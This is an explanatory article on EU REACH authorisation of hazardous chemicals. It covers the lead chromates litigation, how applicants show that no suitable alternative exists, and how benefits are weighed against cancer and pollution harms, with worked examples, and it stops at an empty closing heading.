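# REACH authorisation of hazardous chemicals, the 2019 lead chromates judgment, and permits for dangerous AI capabilities

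## How REACH authorisation works and who decides

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemicals, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). Much of it concerns information. Companies that make or import a substance must register it and provide data on its hazards. Authorisation applies to a list of especially hazardous substances. After a date set by the law, nobody may sell or use them without a time-limited permit, and whoever wants the permit must make the case for it.

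The European Commission, the EU's executive, grants or refuses the permit. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) handles the applications and advises the Commission through two expert committees. Its Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) looks at the danger to people and the environment, while benefits and alternatives are the job of its Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC). Member states then vote in the REACH Committee before the Commission decides.

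The Commission had planned since 2020 to revise REACH but gave up the plan in April 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The procedure below therefore still applies. Minor changes are still possible through committee procedure, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

### Two aims that can pull apart

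Under Article 55, authorisation is meant to keep the internal market running, ensure that the risks from substances of very high concern (SVHCs) are "properly controlled", and progressively replace these substances with suitable alternatives wherever that is economically and technically viable.

Risk control and substitution usually go together, since a company that stops using a carcinogen also stops adding to the risk. But a company can control the risk without replacing the substance. A plant might run a listed solvent in closed equipment and keep exposure below the level at which harm begins, even though a safer solvent that would do the same job is already on the market. Article 60(2) obliges the Commission to grant this plant its permit, and in return the plant must provide a substitution plan that commits it to a timetable for moving to the alternative. A use that exposes workers to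 a carcinogen with no safe level may also continue if no alternative is available and the benefits are large enough.

The legislators did not say which aim prevails. Recital 12 describes the objective as "to encourage and in certain cases to ensure" eventual replacement, but the legislators left others to decide which cases. Sweden and the Commission spent more than four years in the EU courts over one such case, a permit for lead chromate pigments.

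### From hazard to sunset date

A substance enters the system when a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, files a dossier to show that it is an SVHC. Article 57 lists the grounds. The substance may cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction; it may persist in the environment and build up in living things; or there may be scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give "an equivalent level of concern", as with some chemicals that disrupt hormones. These grounds all concern the properties of the substance itself, so the number of people who come into contact with it and its usefulness do not matter at this stage.

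The other member states and ECHA have 60 days to comment. If nobody comments, ECHA puts the substance on the Candidate List, which does not in itself ban it. If somebody does, ECHA sends the dossier within 15 days to its Member State Committee, which has 30 days to reach a unanimous agreement. If the committee fails to agree, the Commission drafts a proposal within three months and the member states vote on it. The Candidate List had 253 entries in April 2026, some of them whole groups of chemicals, according to the compliance firm Landbell Group in *What's happening?* (2026).

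The ban applies to substances on Annex XIV, the Authorisation List. At least every two years, ECHA recommends candidates for the list, normally giving priority to substances that persist and accumulate, that users disperse widely, or that companies sell in high volumes. Interested parties have three months to comment. In February 2026, for example, ECHA opened a consultation on four more substances, as the software vendor APA Engineering (2026) noted. The Commission then decides, again with a vote of the member states. Article 58 also ties the length of the list to ECHA's capacity to process applications, so a substance can remain a candidate for reasons that have little to do with its hazard.

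Each Annex XIV entry has two dates. After the *sunset date*, selling or using the substance is illegal without an authorisation or an exemption. The *latest application date* is at least 18 months earlier. Under the *transitional arrangement*, a company that applies by then may carry on past the sunset date until the Commission decides, however long that takes. A company that applies later must stop at the sunset date and wait for a decision.

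The dates of the lead chromate case, recorded in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), give an idea of how long authorisation takes. The Commission listed the two pigments in February 2012, with a sunset date of 21 May 2015. The supplier, DCC Maastricht, applied on 19 November 2013, two days before the deadline, which fell 18 months before the sunset date. The Commission granted the permit on 7 September 2016. Because its application was pending, the company could lawfully sell the pigments for the more than fifteen months between the sunset date and the decision.

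The ban does not cover some uses, including scientific research, pesticides, motor fuels and mixtures that contain the substance below set concentrations. There is no general exemption for small users. According to ECHA's *How to apply for authorisation* (2017), the authorisation requirement applies to any quantity and throughout the European Economic Area.

### Who may apply, and whom the permit covers

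Manufacturers, importers and downstream users may apply, alone or together. A downstream user is a business that uses the substance in its own work, such as a paint maker buying pigment. A manufacturer outside the EU can act through an "only representative", a company it appoints inside the EU.

A permit's coverage depends on who applies for it. A permit held by a manufacturer or importer can cover customers all the way down the supply chain. ECHA's *Applications for authorisation under REACH* explains that a downstream user's permit covers that user, its own customers and its immediate supplier, but nobody further up. Customers who rely on a supplier's permit do not apply themselves, but they must keep to its conditions and notify ECHA within three months of the first delivery.

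This spares small firms much work, but it can weaken the evidence. A supplier that applies on behalf of all its customers has to describe exposure, benefits and possible alternatives in workshops it does not run. In a paper for its management board, ECHA (2016) reported a continuing dispute over these "upstream" applications. Environmental groups argued that their breadth made it hard to discuss alternatives properly. Industry replied that companies should not be penalised, for instance with shorter permits, for using an option the law gives them. The lead chromate application was an upstream one, in which a single supplier applied for six uses of two pigments, and other companies carried out most of those uses.

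The application must contain a chemical safety report, which describes how the substance is used and who is exposed to it, and an analysis of alternatives. If that analysis finds a suitable alternative, the applicant must add a substitution plan. A socio-economic analysis is formally optional, but every applicant up to March 2016 had supplied one. The fee rises with the number of substances, uses and applicants, and small firms can get a discount of up to 90%.

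### Two routes to a permit

Under Article 60(2), the *adequate control route*, the Commission must grant the permit if the risk is adequately controlled. In practice, this means the applicant's exposure figure must stay below the derived no-effect level (for people) or the predicted no-effect concentration (for the environment).

For certain carcinogens that damage genes, toxicologists cannot identify a dose low enough to be harmless. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *MDA og Moca* (2026) describes three such substances on Annex XIV, all used in making plastics and rubber. Applicants cannot show that exposure to these *non-threshold substances* stays below a safe level, so Article 60(3) excludes them from the adequate control route. The same article excludes substances that persist and accumulate, since even a small release adds to what is already in the environment.

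Under the remaining route, the *socio-economic route* of Article 60(4), the Commission may grant a permit only if the socio-economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Even a very profitable use is therefore refused if something safer would do the job. The applicant must show that there is no alternative and the Commission must verify it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2021. This kind of rule might be called a permit by justification, since it forbids an activity unless the applicant shows that it is needed and worth its risk.

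Substances with a threshold can also fall under the socio-economic route if exposure exceeds that threshold. As ECHA pointed out, the applicant does not choose the route. It depends largely on how RAC assesses the exposure data.

### From application to decision

The table shows the time limits that apply once ECHA has the application and the fee. It combines those in Article 64 with those in ECHA's *Handling applications for authorisation and review reports under REACH* (2023).

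| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on alternatives | Anyone with information | 8 weeks |
| Draft opinions | RAC and SEAC | 10 months from receipt, consultation included; 5 months if the applicant reuses the file behind an existing permit |
| Comments on the drafts | Applicant | 1 month to give notice, 2 months to send them |
| Final opinions | RAC and SEAC | 2 months from the applicant's comments |
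| Forwarding to the Commission | ECHA | 15 days |
| Draft decision | Commission | 3 months from receipt of the opinions |
| Vote on the draft | REACH Committee | No limit in Article 64 |
| Final decision | Commission | No limit in Article 64 |

Companies that sell a safer product can describe it in the consultation, and the committees can ask those companies and the applicant further questions. RAC then assesses the risk and whether the protective measures work, while SEAC assesses the benefits and the alternatives. Both committees give an opinion on every application, whichever route it ends up on, and recommend conditions and a length for the permit.

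None of this binds the Commission, which under Article 60 only has to take the opinions "into account". ECHA's committees have sometimes blurred the line between advising and deciding. In a 2014 opinion on recycling plastic that contains DEHP, a softening agent, SEAC concluded that authorisation "would be proportional". The European Parliament objected in a resolution of November 2015 that the committees were drifting into policymaking. ECHA conceded that the wording was inappropriate, because judging proportionality is not SEAC's job in authorisation cases. In its standard wording, SEAC states only that the applicant used an acceptable method and that SEAC has no reservations that would change the applicant's conclusion that benefits outweigh risks. A favourable opinion is therefore a check on the applicant's calculations, and the Commission still has to make the judgement.

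Member states have more power over the outcome than ECHA does. Under the EU's general committee rules, if a qualified majority of member states votes against the Commission's draft, the Commission cannot adopt it unless it amends the text or wins on appeal to a second committee of member states.

The missing time limits at the end of the table matter because, under the transitional arrangement, an applicant who filed in time can continue the use while the Commission deliberates. The applicant loses nothing from a delay and may even gain, since the conditions that a permit would impose do not yet apply.

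### Conditions, monitoring and review

A permit names its holder, the substance and the use, and normally comes with conditions, which may include measuring exposure at the workplace. Whatever the conditions, Article 60(10) requires the holder to reduce exposure as far as is technically and practically possible, even if it already meets the no-effect level.

Every permit also has a *review period*, which the Commission sets case by case, usually at four, seven or twelve years. For the lead chromates, the periods ended four years after the sunset date for two uses and seven years after it for the other four. ECHA warns applicants that the period may be shorter than the time they need to switch, because the purpose of the review is to check their progress.

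A holder who wants to continue the use must file a review report, with an updated analysis of alternatives, at least 18 months before the period ends. If a suitable alternative has appeared, the holder must also submit a substitution plan. Filing the report keeps the permit valid until the Commission decides on the review, even if the original end date passes. If the holder files no report, the permit lapses automatically when the period ends and the use must stop.

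Article 61 also lets the Commission reopen a permit at any time if the risk or the socio-economic impact has changed, or if new information on substitutes emerges. It may suspend a permit if the danger is serious and immediate. In 2026 the Commission extended many permits for chromium compounds to 1 July 2030, according to the compliance-data vendor CDX.

### How restriction differs

REACH's other main instrument is restriction, a limit or ban that applies to everyone. To restrict a substance, an authority has to show that it poses an unacceptable risk that calls for EU-wide action, and companies can carry on as before until the Commission adopts the measure. Under authorisation, the authorities need only establish the hazard and list the substance. The ban then takes effect on a set date, and each applicant has to show why its use should continue.

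The authorities' burden can be heavy. Five national authorities prepared the proposal to restrict PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals. According to *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026), by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, the authorities registered their intention in July 2021, and SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. The Commission decides after that.

However, restriction can cover goods that authorisation cannot. EU manufacturers had already phased out the carcinogen 2,4-dinitrotoluene, but imported articles could still contain it because the authorisation requirement does not apply to them, as the testing firm Eurofins explained in *Chemicals* (2026). In April 2026, the Commission restricted the substance in both imported and EU-made articles.

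## Showing that no suitable alternative exists

On the socio-economic route, an application can be refused solely because the applicant has not shown that no suitable alternative exists. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022), the European Commission found that the supplier of the lead chromate pigments had not met this condition, so it saw no need to weigh the benefits against the risks.

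Under Article 62(4)(e), the analysis of alternatives covers their risks, whether switching to them is technically and economically feasible and, "if appropriate", the applicant's research. Under Article 60(5), the Commission must then consider "all relevant aspects", including whether a switch would reduce the overall risk and whether it is feasible for the applicant.

ECHA's *Guidance on the preparation of an application for authorisation* (2021) defines an alternative as a possible replacement for the function of the listed substance. It could be another substance, a different process, or a change to the end product that makes the substance unnecessary. In one example from metal plating, a listed substance forms a layer of foam on the bath that keeps harmful mist away from workers. Other foaming agents break down during the process, but a company could enclose the tank or improve the ventilation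 instead. For some kinds of plating, it could also switch to a less hazardous form of the metal, which would remove the need to suppress mist.

### From function to candidates

The analysis starts with the substance's task and the conditions in which it performs it. In ECHA's example, an applicant uses a solvent to degrease steel tubes for aircraft and medical devices, with an internal diameter of 1 to 5 mm. Many other products can degrease metal, but water-based cleaning can leave stains and oxidation, and mechanical cleaning cannot easily reach inside the tubes.

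The applicant turns these needs into criteria, each with a tolerance. No grease may show when the tube is heated to 200°C, with zero tolerance. The tube must dry in under a minute, with a tolerance of 15 seconds. Degreasing and drying together must take no more than seven minutes, with a tolerance of one minute. An assessor can then ask where each figure comes from. The seven-minute limit, for example, protects the factory's output. A slower solvent might clean the tubes just as well, and the objection to it would be its cost to the factory.

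After setting the criteria, the applicant looks for possible alternatives among its suppliers and customers, in journals and patent databases, and at universities. ECHA advises applicants to list even plainly unsuitable candidates, with a brief explanation, to show that the search was broad. Suppliers should not rule out an alternative merely because they do not sell it. Products already on the market deserve the most attention. According to ECHA's *Checklist for preparing an application for authorisation or a review report* (2017), an applicant must justify rejecting an alternative that its competitors use.

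### How broadly to define the use

The committees and the Commission decide on each use separately, so the definition of the use determines what an alternative must be able to do. ECHA recommends that the name of a use include the substance's function, the end product and the market sector. For example, one applicant asked to use trichloroethylene as a solvent to extract bitumen in asphalt analysis.

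In an invented example, a company coats steel parts with a primer that contains a listed carcinogen. Most of the parts are garden gates, but some are flanges for industrial furnaces, which reach 500°C. A competitor sells a safer primer at a similar price, but it burns off at 250°C.

If the company applies for "coating metal", it cannot show that there is no suitable alternative, because the competitor's safer primer works on gates. It then risks losing the permit for the flanges too. If it applies to use the same carcinogen in the same factory for "coating furnace flanges that must survive 500°C", the competitor's primer fails the test and the company meets the condition.

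The company might defend the broad use on the grounds that the safer primer cannot replace the old one on every part. If the committees accepted this, the company would get a permit to use the old primer on gates, where the safer one works, because the safer one does not work on flanges. This is one reason environmental groups object to broad upstream applications. The committees cannot split the use themselves, because ECHA does not divide a broad use into narrower ones during its evaluation. ECHA warns applicants that a broad use may bring them a short review period or even a refusal. A narrow use makes the case clearer and may earn a longer permit, although an applicant with many products may have to pay for several sets of documents.

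But a narrow definition can also be abused. Suppose the flanges never get hotter than 200°C in service, and the company chose 500°C because its current primer can withstand it. The requirement would reflect the primer rather than the job, and would exclude a competitor's product that is good enough. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the job requires the stated temperature, such as a safety standard or measurements from a working furnace.

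The function can also be defined broadly or narrowly. *How to find and analyse alternatives in the Authorisation Process* (2018), by the safer-chemicals campaign group ChemSec and the environmental law charity ClientEarth, distinguishes three levels, using the chemical BPA in till receipts as an example. BPA's chemical function is to pass a proton to a dye, which then shows colour. Its end-use function is to create a printed image on paper, and the service is to give the customer a record of the sale. Only another chemical can fulfil the chemical function, but an electronic receipt can provide the service. ChemSec complained that most applicants consider only the chemical function.

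The use can be defined narrowly and the function broadly. The company would then have to make a separate case for the flanges and consider a flange made of an alloy that needs no primer.

### Testing each candidate

A candidate alternative has to pass four tests: risk, technical feasibility, economic feasibility and availability. The applicant can apply them in any order and can stop examining a candidate once it has clearly failed one.

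The alternative must first reduce the overall risk, taking protective measures into account. Assessing this can mean comparing very different harms, such as the toxicity of a solvent and the greenhouse gases from a process that uses more energy. New technologies also tend to have less data behind them. ECHA therefore tells applicants to draw conclusions from weaker data cautiously but not to leave it out, since that could make it harder to consider new alternatives.

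Technical feasibility depends on whether the alternative can do the job once the applicant has adapted its process. Almost any switch requires some adaptation, so an applicant cannot reject an alternative just because it does not work in the existing equipment. In offset printing, for example, the alternative substance made some rubber rollers swell. Printers could use it after changing the material of the rollers, though they had to test the new ones first.

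Economic feasibility concerns the applicant's own costs and revenues, including any costs it can pass on to customers. Lost jobs and better health belong to the separate weighing of benefits and risks. One criterion that ECHA suggests is a positive net present value, which is the sum of each year's revenue minus costs, with later years discounted:

NPV = Σ (Rₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Rₜ and Cₜ are the revenue and costs in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate. Suppose the switch costs €500,000 at the outset and the new production line earns €100,000 a year more than it costs to run. At a discount rate of 4%, the net present value over seven years is about €100,000, so the alternative is feasible, but over five years it is about minus €55,000, so the alternative is not feasible. An assessor should therefore check the number of years as carefully as the prices.

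Applicants often have a reasonable argument that competition makes an alternative unaffordable. In ECHA's example, a company in a market with some 60 producers and cheap imports would lose its customers if it raised its prices to pay for the switch. The applicant has to support such an argument with data. ECHA may not accept a bare statement that an alternative is unaffordable, particularly if other applicants have found it suitable.

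Finally, the applicant must be able to get the alternative in sufficient quantity and quality without undue delay. The alternative must also meet the legal requirements. For example, a substance may need to be registered under REACH, and a rebuilt plant may need an environmental permit.

### How much performance may be lost

Many safer products perform slightly worse. The applicant cannot rule them out for that reason alone, because the Court of Justice of the European Union has rejected the view that any loss of performance disqualifies an alternative. Whether an alternative is suitable therefore depends on how much loss users must accept.

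In recital 8 of its 2022 refusal, the Commission said that an alternative is technically feasible if it offers the performance "necessary for the use applied for". If the alternative falls short, the applicant must show that it or its customers cannot make up for the loss "by applying an additional effort which is reasonable". The Commission may depart from this rule in particular circumstances.

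Suppose the safer primer protects a gate for eight years and the old one for twelve. The company could apply a second coat, or the owner could repaint the gate sooner. If that costs little, the safer primer remains feasible. But on the furnace flange, the safer primer burns off however many coats the company applies, and the applicant can show this with a simple test.

Most disputes will fall somewhere in between, and the rule gives little guidance on them. The Commission gave no figure for a reasonable effort and said only that it depends on the circumstances of the case. But under the rule, a test report showing that the old product performs better is no longer enough. The applicant also has to show what it would take to close the gap and why that effort would be unreasonable.

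### Suitable in general and suitable for the applicant

An alternative may work for most of an industry but not for one company. Before the General Court's 2019 judgment on the lead chromates, the European Commission did not ask whether alternatives were available in general. It explained how it would do so in its May 2020 note, *Assessment of Alternatives*.

According to the note, an alternative is suitable in general if it is safer than the listed substance and meets three further criteria:

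- It works outside the laboratory and without exceptional conditions.
- It is technically and economically feasible in the EU.
- It is available, considering production capacity and the legal requirements for selling it.

An alternative must also be ready by the sunset date or, if the company applied after the latest application date, by the date of the Commission's decision. A product still in development does not count, even at an advanced stage. If an alternative meets these requirements, the company must examine whether the alternative is feasible for the company and its downstream users. The table shows the possible results on the socio-economic route.

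| Suitable in general? | Feasible for the applicant and its users? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Does not arise | Permit possible if benefits outweigh risks; no substitution plan required |
| Yes | No | Permit possible if benefits outweigh risks and the applicant submits a substitution plan |
| Yes | Yes | No permit |

Because the burden of proof is on the applicant, the Commission cannot grant the permit if uncertainty about the alternatives remains.

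Suppose the safer primer has to harden in an oven. The large coating firms all have ovens, but the applicant won't have room for one until it moves to a new building in two years. The safer primer is then suitable in general but not yet feasible for this applicant, which may get a permit for the gates if it commits to a plan for the move. Its competitors have already paid for their ovens, so the arrangement favours the company that waited. The substitution plan is meant to keep that advantage temporary.

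Article 62(4)(f) requires the plan to include a timetable. ECHA also expects the applicant to say who will carry out each step, why it will take that long, what might go wrong and how the applicant would respond. In one example, the producer of a replacement can supply only a quarter of the quantity needed, and the applicant allows twelve months for production to grow. The plan may also include research to make an alternative feasible.

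ECHA's committees use the plan to recommend how long the permit should last, but the holder does not have to submit an updated plan until the review. A company that falls behind may therefore not have to explain the delay for several years, unless the Commission has set conditions that require earlier reports.

An applicant that finds no suitable alternative available in general does not need a substitution plan, but it should describe its research in the analysis of alternatives. If it is doing no research, ECHA recommends a shorter review period.

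### How rival suppliers submit evidence

An applicant may not know of every alternative, and it has little reason to publicise those it knows of. The public consultation is supposed to fill these gaps. ECHA holds a separate consultation for each use in each application, and contributors can include the makers of safer products, researchers, trade unions and environmental groups.

According to ECHA's *Submission of information on alternatives by interested third parties* (2015), the committees judge a contribution by its relevance, quality and completeness. A complete contribution covers technical feasibility, economic feasibility and the reduction in risk. Covering all three is difficult for an outsider, who sees only a general description of the use and the public versions of the applicant's reports. The applicant may black out business secrets in those versions, although ECHA asks it to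 justify each deletion and advises against removing large blocks of text.

The supplier of an alternative can also protect its confidential information. It can submit a complete version for the committees and a public version with the confidential parts blacked out. To justify the deletions, it must explain its commercial interest, the harm that publication would cause and how long the information needs to stay secret. The committees consider the complete version when they form their opinion, but they can share only the public version with the applicant and refer only to that version in the final opinion.

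This puts the supplier in an awkward position. Suppose a small firm has a primer that withstands 550°C because of an additive it has not yet patented. Its competitors may guess how it did this if it publishes the temperature, but if the firm blacks the temperature out, the committees cannot ask the applicant whether a primer with that heat resistance would work on its flanges.

ECHA says the committees will probably ask the applicant about any alternative that a third party proposes, because the law assesses feasibility from the applicant's point of view. They may also hold a "trialogue", a meeting with the applicant to which they can invite the third party.

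### Whether the evidence reaches the committees

In *How to find and analyse alternatives in the authorisation process* (2018), ChemSec and ClientEarth argued that this system often fails. Their first concern was that an applicant needs SEAC to find no suitable alternative and so has an incentive to leave some out. They cited Gruppo Colle, which applied to use sodium dichromate to dye wool. It based its conclusion about one group of alternatives on a yellow dye, although the permit it eventually received was for dark colours, and it omitted the most relevant product. In another case, several companies applying to use chromium compounds on aircraft did not list chromium-free products that some of them had developed themselves.

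REACHReady (2024), which advises companies on complying with REACH, sees an incentive in the other direction and urged applicants to make the analysis "robust, and impartial". The standard fee is more than €54,000, and a company that overlooks an alternative may lose that money if somebody mentions the alternative in the consultation. This is a good reason to be honest if the consultation does bring out overlooked alternatives.

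ChemSec doubted that the consultations bring out information on alternatives. Suppliers of alternatives had told ChemSec that they often did not know about the consultations, and in the Gruppo Colle case they found out very late. Others knew but had commercial reasons to stay silent. The coating company Oerlikon pointed out at a conference in 2017 that applicants are often "high potential customers", whom a supplier would have to contradict in public. The Netherlands and Sweden also reported that third parties seldom submit information on alternatives.

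Submissions to the consultation can still change the outcome of a case. In 2022 the Commission departed from SEAC's opinion on the lead chromates, relying partly on submissions from rival paint makers and their customers.

According to ChemSec, SEAC assumed in its guide on economic feasibility that a company would switch to an alternative if switching cost less than applying for a permit. An application would then be evidence that the alternatives were too expensive, which gave SEAC a reason to trust applicants. ChemSec replied that this moves the burden of proof from the applicant to third parties, and that companies apply even when others already use an alternative widely. An application also shows, at most, that switching costs more than applying, and a large company might easily afford several times the cost of applying.

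Applicants often say that an alternative is not good enough for their particular product. In a case involving the chemicals company Lanxess, the applicant rejected the suppliers' claim that their technology was ready for cars. A few months later, according to ChemSec, Volkswagen released a model that used Oerlikon's version of it. This suggests that SEAC should have questioned the applicant's answer more closely, although one car model does not prove that the technology would have worked for everyone covered by the application.

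ECHA holds that an alternative that suits one company may not suit another, and Article 60(5) provides a sound basis for this. Its guidance recognises that customers in aerospace and medical devices have to approve changes, which can take years. ClientEarth's *Lead chromate case & SEAC* (2021) accepted that customer requirements can count but asked for better evidence of them. ClientEarth welcomed the new definition of alternatives "available in general" and the systematic requests for substitution plans, but complained that SEAC still compared alternatives with the performance of the listed substance instead of asking what the end use required.

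In Hapoc's application for decorative chromium plating, SEAC acknowledged that its conclusion ultimately relied on arguments about the "aesthetic preferences of final customers". One committee member dissented because Hapoc had not convincingly shown that the detailed appearance of some plated parts affects demand for a whole car. ClientEarth wanted applicants to document such preferences for a representative majority of customers, and to show that those customers knew about the hazard and the alternatives.

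ChemSec and ClientEarth also proposed a way to get evidence from companies that would not volunteer it. When two companies want to merge, the Commission asks them for the contact details of their main competitors and customers and sends those firms questionnaires. In 2009, when the chemicals company BASF wanted to buy its rival Ciba, this allowed the Commission to correct BASF's overstatement of the number of competitors in one market. ECHA could do something similar under current law, since Article 64(3) allows SEAC to request information on alternatives from third parties. ECHA would need more staff, but suppliers might find it easier to answer an official request than to come forward against a potential customer.

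After these proposals, EEB (a federation of environmental groups) and ChemSec (2024) argued that the system still put suppliers of alternatives at a disadvantage. They called for fees, rising over time, on the most harmful chemicals. In a working paper that year, the European Commission (2024) announced a twelve-month study of how to improve substitution under REACH, supported by two workshops. One aim of the first, on 1 March 2024, was to share experience of analyses of alternatives and substitution plans in EU countries and elsewhere.

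## Weighing the benefits of continued use against the harm

An applicant on the socio-economic route who has shown that no suitable alternative exists must still show that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk. The usual evidence is a socio-economic analysis, which compares continued use under the permit with the *non-use scenario*, the applicant's account of what it would do without the permit. The benefit of continued use is whatever society would lose in the non-use scenario. The harm is the illness and pollution that stopping the use would prevent.

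### From the non-use scenario to the comparison

ECHA's *Guidance on the preparation of socio-economic analysis* (2011) sets out the order of the steps. The applicant first describes the use it wants to continue, then what it would do if authorisation were refused (the non-use scenario). It might close the business, move the work outside the EU or switch to a more expensive process. The applicant also decides which supply chains, years and countries the analysis covers.

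The applicant then estimates the differences between the two scenarios. Its own loss is the profit it would no longer earn, not the turnover, because a company that stops making something also stops paying for materials and energy. For a firm with a turnover of €4 million and a profit of €400,000, using turnover would inflate the loss tenfold. Lost jobs count separately, often as the wages workers lose until they find new work. Customers may have to pay more or accept a worse product. But competitors may take over the orders, and their extra profit reduces the loss to society.

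To put a monetary value on the harm, the applicant uses the number of people exposed and their individual risk, both taken from the chemical safety report. In its training slides, ECHA recommends discounting later amounts at 4% a year. The applicant then compares the total harm with the total benefits, checks whether uncertain assumptions could reverse the result, and considers who gains and who loses.

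### Putting a price on a cancer risk

Chromium(VI) compounds, which platers use to coat metal, can cause lung cancer, and RAC could not establish a safe level of exposure. It therefore agreed on an estimate of how risk rises with exposure, set out in ECHA's *Application for Authorisation* (2013). Over a 40-year working life, each microgram of chromium(VI) per cubic metre of workplace air (µg/m³) adds 4 in 1,000 to a worker's risk of dying of lung cancer.

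The slope comes from studies of workers in Baltimore and Painesville in the United States. The studies indicated that 40 years at 12.5 µg/m³ would roughly double the risk of lung cancer. About 5% of people would die of the disease anyway, so doubling the risk adds another 5 percentage points. Dividing by 12.5 gives the added risk per microgram:

0.05 × (2 − 1) / 12.5 = 0.004

RAC assumed that the risk falls in a straight line down to zero exposure. It acknowledged that this may overstate the risk at low exposures, but the evidence did not justify assuming a threshold. It also applies the slope to barely soluble chromates, which may be less potent. People who live near a plant breathe its air day and night, so for them RAC uses a steeper slope of 29 in 1,000 per microgram over 70 years.

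For workers, the calculation is:

expected deaths = *N* × *C* × 0.004 × *T* / 40

Here *N* is the number of exposed workers, *C* is the average concentration in µg/m³ and *T* is the number of years the use continues.

The prices are in ECHA's *Reference willingness-to-pay values for monetising chemicals health impacts* (2023). In 2024 euros, SEAC's reference value is €4.7 million to €6.6 million for a premature death and €540,000 for a case of cancer illness. To value cancer, researchers surveyed about 3,400 people in the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in 2014. They described a 25 in 1,000 chance of developing cancer within five years and the pain and disruption the illness might bring, then used a series of choices to find out what people would pay to reduce the risk.

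If 1,000 people would each pay €540 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 1,000, they would together pay €540,000 to prevent one expected case. The values describe what people would pay to avoid small risks. They do not include medical treatment or lost working time, which the analyst has to add. SEAC called the reference values the best available. It allows applicants to use others if they justify the choice and also show the result with the reference values. EAERE (2025), an association of environmental economists, reports that the OECD has since commissioned new surveys, including one on non-fatal cancer.

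### One plating firm, three non-use scenarios

Suppose a small firm plates door handles and wants to continue using chromium(VI) for seven years. All the facts about this firm are invented. It employs 40 people, 25 of whom work near the baths and breathe air with 2 µg/m³ of chromium(VI). The expected number of deaths is:

25 × 2 × 0.004 × 7 / 40 = 0.035

Seven years of plating at 29 such firms would cause about one death. The example uses the higher value of €6.6 million for each death and adds €540,000 for the illness that precedes it. It also assumes one non-fatal case for every four deaths. The harm is then about €36,000 a year, or €218,000 over seven years, discounted at 4%.

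This calculation counts each cancer in the year of the exposure that causes it. If the cancers appear 20 years later and the firm discounts them from that date, the harm falls by more than half, to about €100,000. A reader could easily overlook this choice of date.

The benefit depends on what the firm says it would do without a permit. The table uses invented costs and the same discount rate.

| Non-use scenario | What the permit avoids | Benefit of continued use | Benefit per €1 of harm |
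|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | €400,000 a year in lost profit; nine months' wages for 40 people at €32,000 a year; €100,000 a year in extra costs for customers | €3.96 million | €18 |
| Relocation outside the EU | €900,000 in moving costs; nine months' wages for 25 people; €80,000 a year in transport | €1.98 million | €9 |
| Switching to a safer process | €150,000 in new equipment; €10,000 a year in running costs | €0.21 million | €0.96 |

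The workers and their exposure are the same in every row, but the benefit is almost 19 times larger if the firm closes than if it switches. The benefits therefore easily outweigh the harm if the Commission accepts that the firm would close, but fall just short if it concludes that the firm would switch.

The firm's claim that it would close is hard to believe if switching costs €210,000, since it expects to earn €2.4 million in profits over the same period. An assessor should therefore ask why the applicant would not choose the cheapest option. The firm might have a good answer, for instance that the safer coating peels off within a month. But that answer belongs to the analysis of alternatives, so a mistake in that analysis also distorts the weighing of benefits and harm. An applicant who wrongly rules out a cheap substitute passes the alternatives test and can also claim a much larger benefit.

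Even if the firm would close, the €3.96 million figure may be too high. If other EU platers took over its orders and earned an extra €300,000 a year, the loss to society would fall to €2.16 million. They might also hire some of its workers.

If a refusal leads the firm to carry on plating outside the EU at the same exposure, the cancer risk moves to other workers. This counts as avoided harm only if the analysis leaves those workers out. ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) describes a relocation by a company that used less than 10 kg a year of a listed solvent, 1,2-dichloroethane, in developing a cancer treatment. Its foreign owner moved production out of the EU because it considered an application for authorisation too uncertain.

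The same calculation can also give the exposure at which harm would equal benefit. In the closure scenario, this is about 36 µg/m³ of chromium(VI) in the air. The EU's binding workplace limit has been 5 µg/m³ since January 2025. So if the Commission accepts the closure scenario, the benefit of this firm's continued use exceeds the harm at any legal exposure, and measuring the air more accurately would not change the result.

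### When nobody can price the harm

For some substances, scientists cannot say how many cases of illness or how much damage a given release will cause. The same problem arises with many possible harms from AI. The OECD also found few studies that put an economic value on the environmental effects of chemicals, especially damage to ecosystems.

One way round this is cost-effectiveness analysis, which asks how much it costs to prevent each kilogram of pollution. ChemSec's *Lost at SEA* (2019) notes that ECHA planned to use it for persistent pollutants because the benefits of ending their use are so hard to value. The ratio is:

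cost per kilogram avoided = annual benefit of continued use / annual emissions

The committees took this approach with octylphenol ethoxylates, which manufacturers use in products such as diagnostic test kits. These chemicals can break down into substances that disrupt fish hormones. RAC could not reliably establish a safe concentration in water, so it and SEAC used the quantity released as a stand-in for the risk. According to ECHA, continued use was worth about €3.7 billion a year and released 8,645 kg, or about €430,000 per kilogram.

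Stopping the use would be worthwhile only if each kilogram did more than €430,000 worth of damage. This figure does not measure the actual damage, so the Commission still has to judge whether the damage could be that high.

That judgement is easier when the ratios are far apart. Coal tar pitch and anthracene oil both contain polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of persistent pollutants. The benefit of using the pitch was only about €14 per kilogram of these pollutants released, compared with about €2.5 million for the oil. Someone who could not put a price on the pollutants might still be confident that a kilogram does more than €14 of damage. An authority that permits a use at €14 per kilogram is in effect judging that the damage is no greater than that.

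However, the ratio depends on the emissions estimate. The applications implied releases of 8.6 tonnes of octylphenol ethoxylates a year, but ECHA found about one tonne in the EU's pollution register. ECHA suggested the gap might arise because hospitals burn some of the test kits after use and sewers dilute what hospitals release, so the register may miss some of it. If the register were right, the break-even point would be nearly nine times higher. Annual figures also don't show how persistent pollutants build up, so they miss the damage that a kilogram released this year may still do decades after the permit ends.

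### What reviews of real applications found

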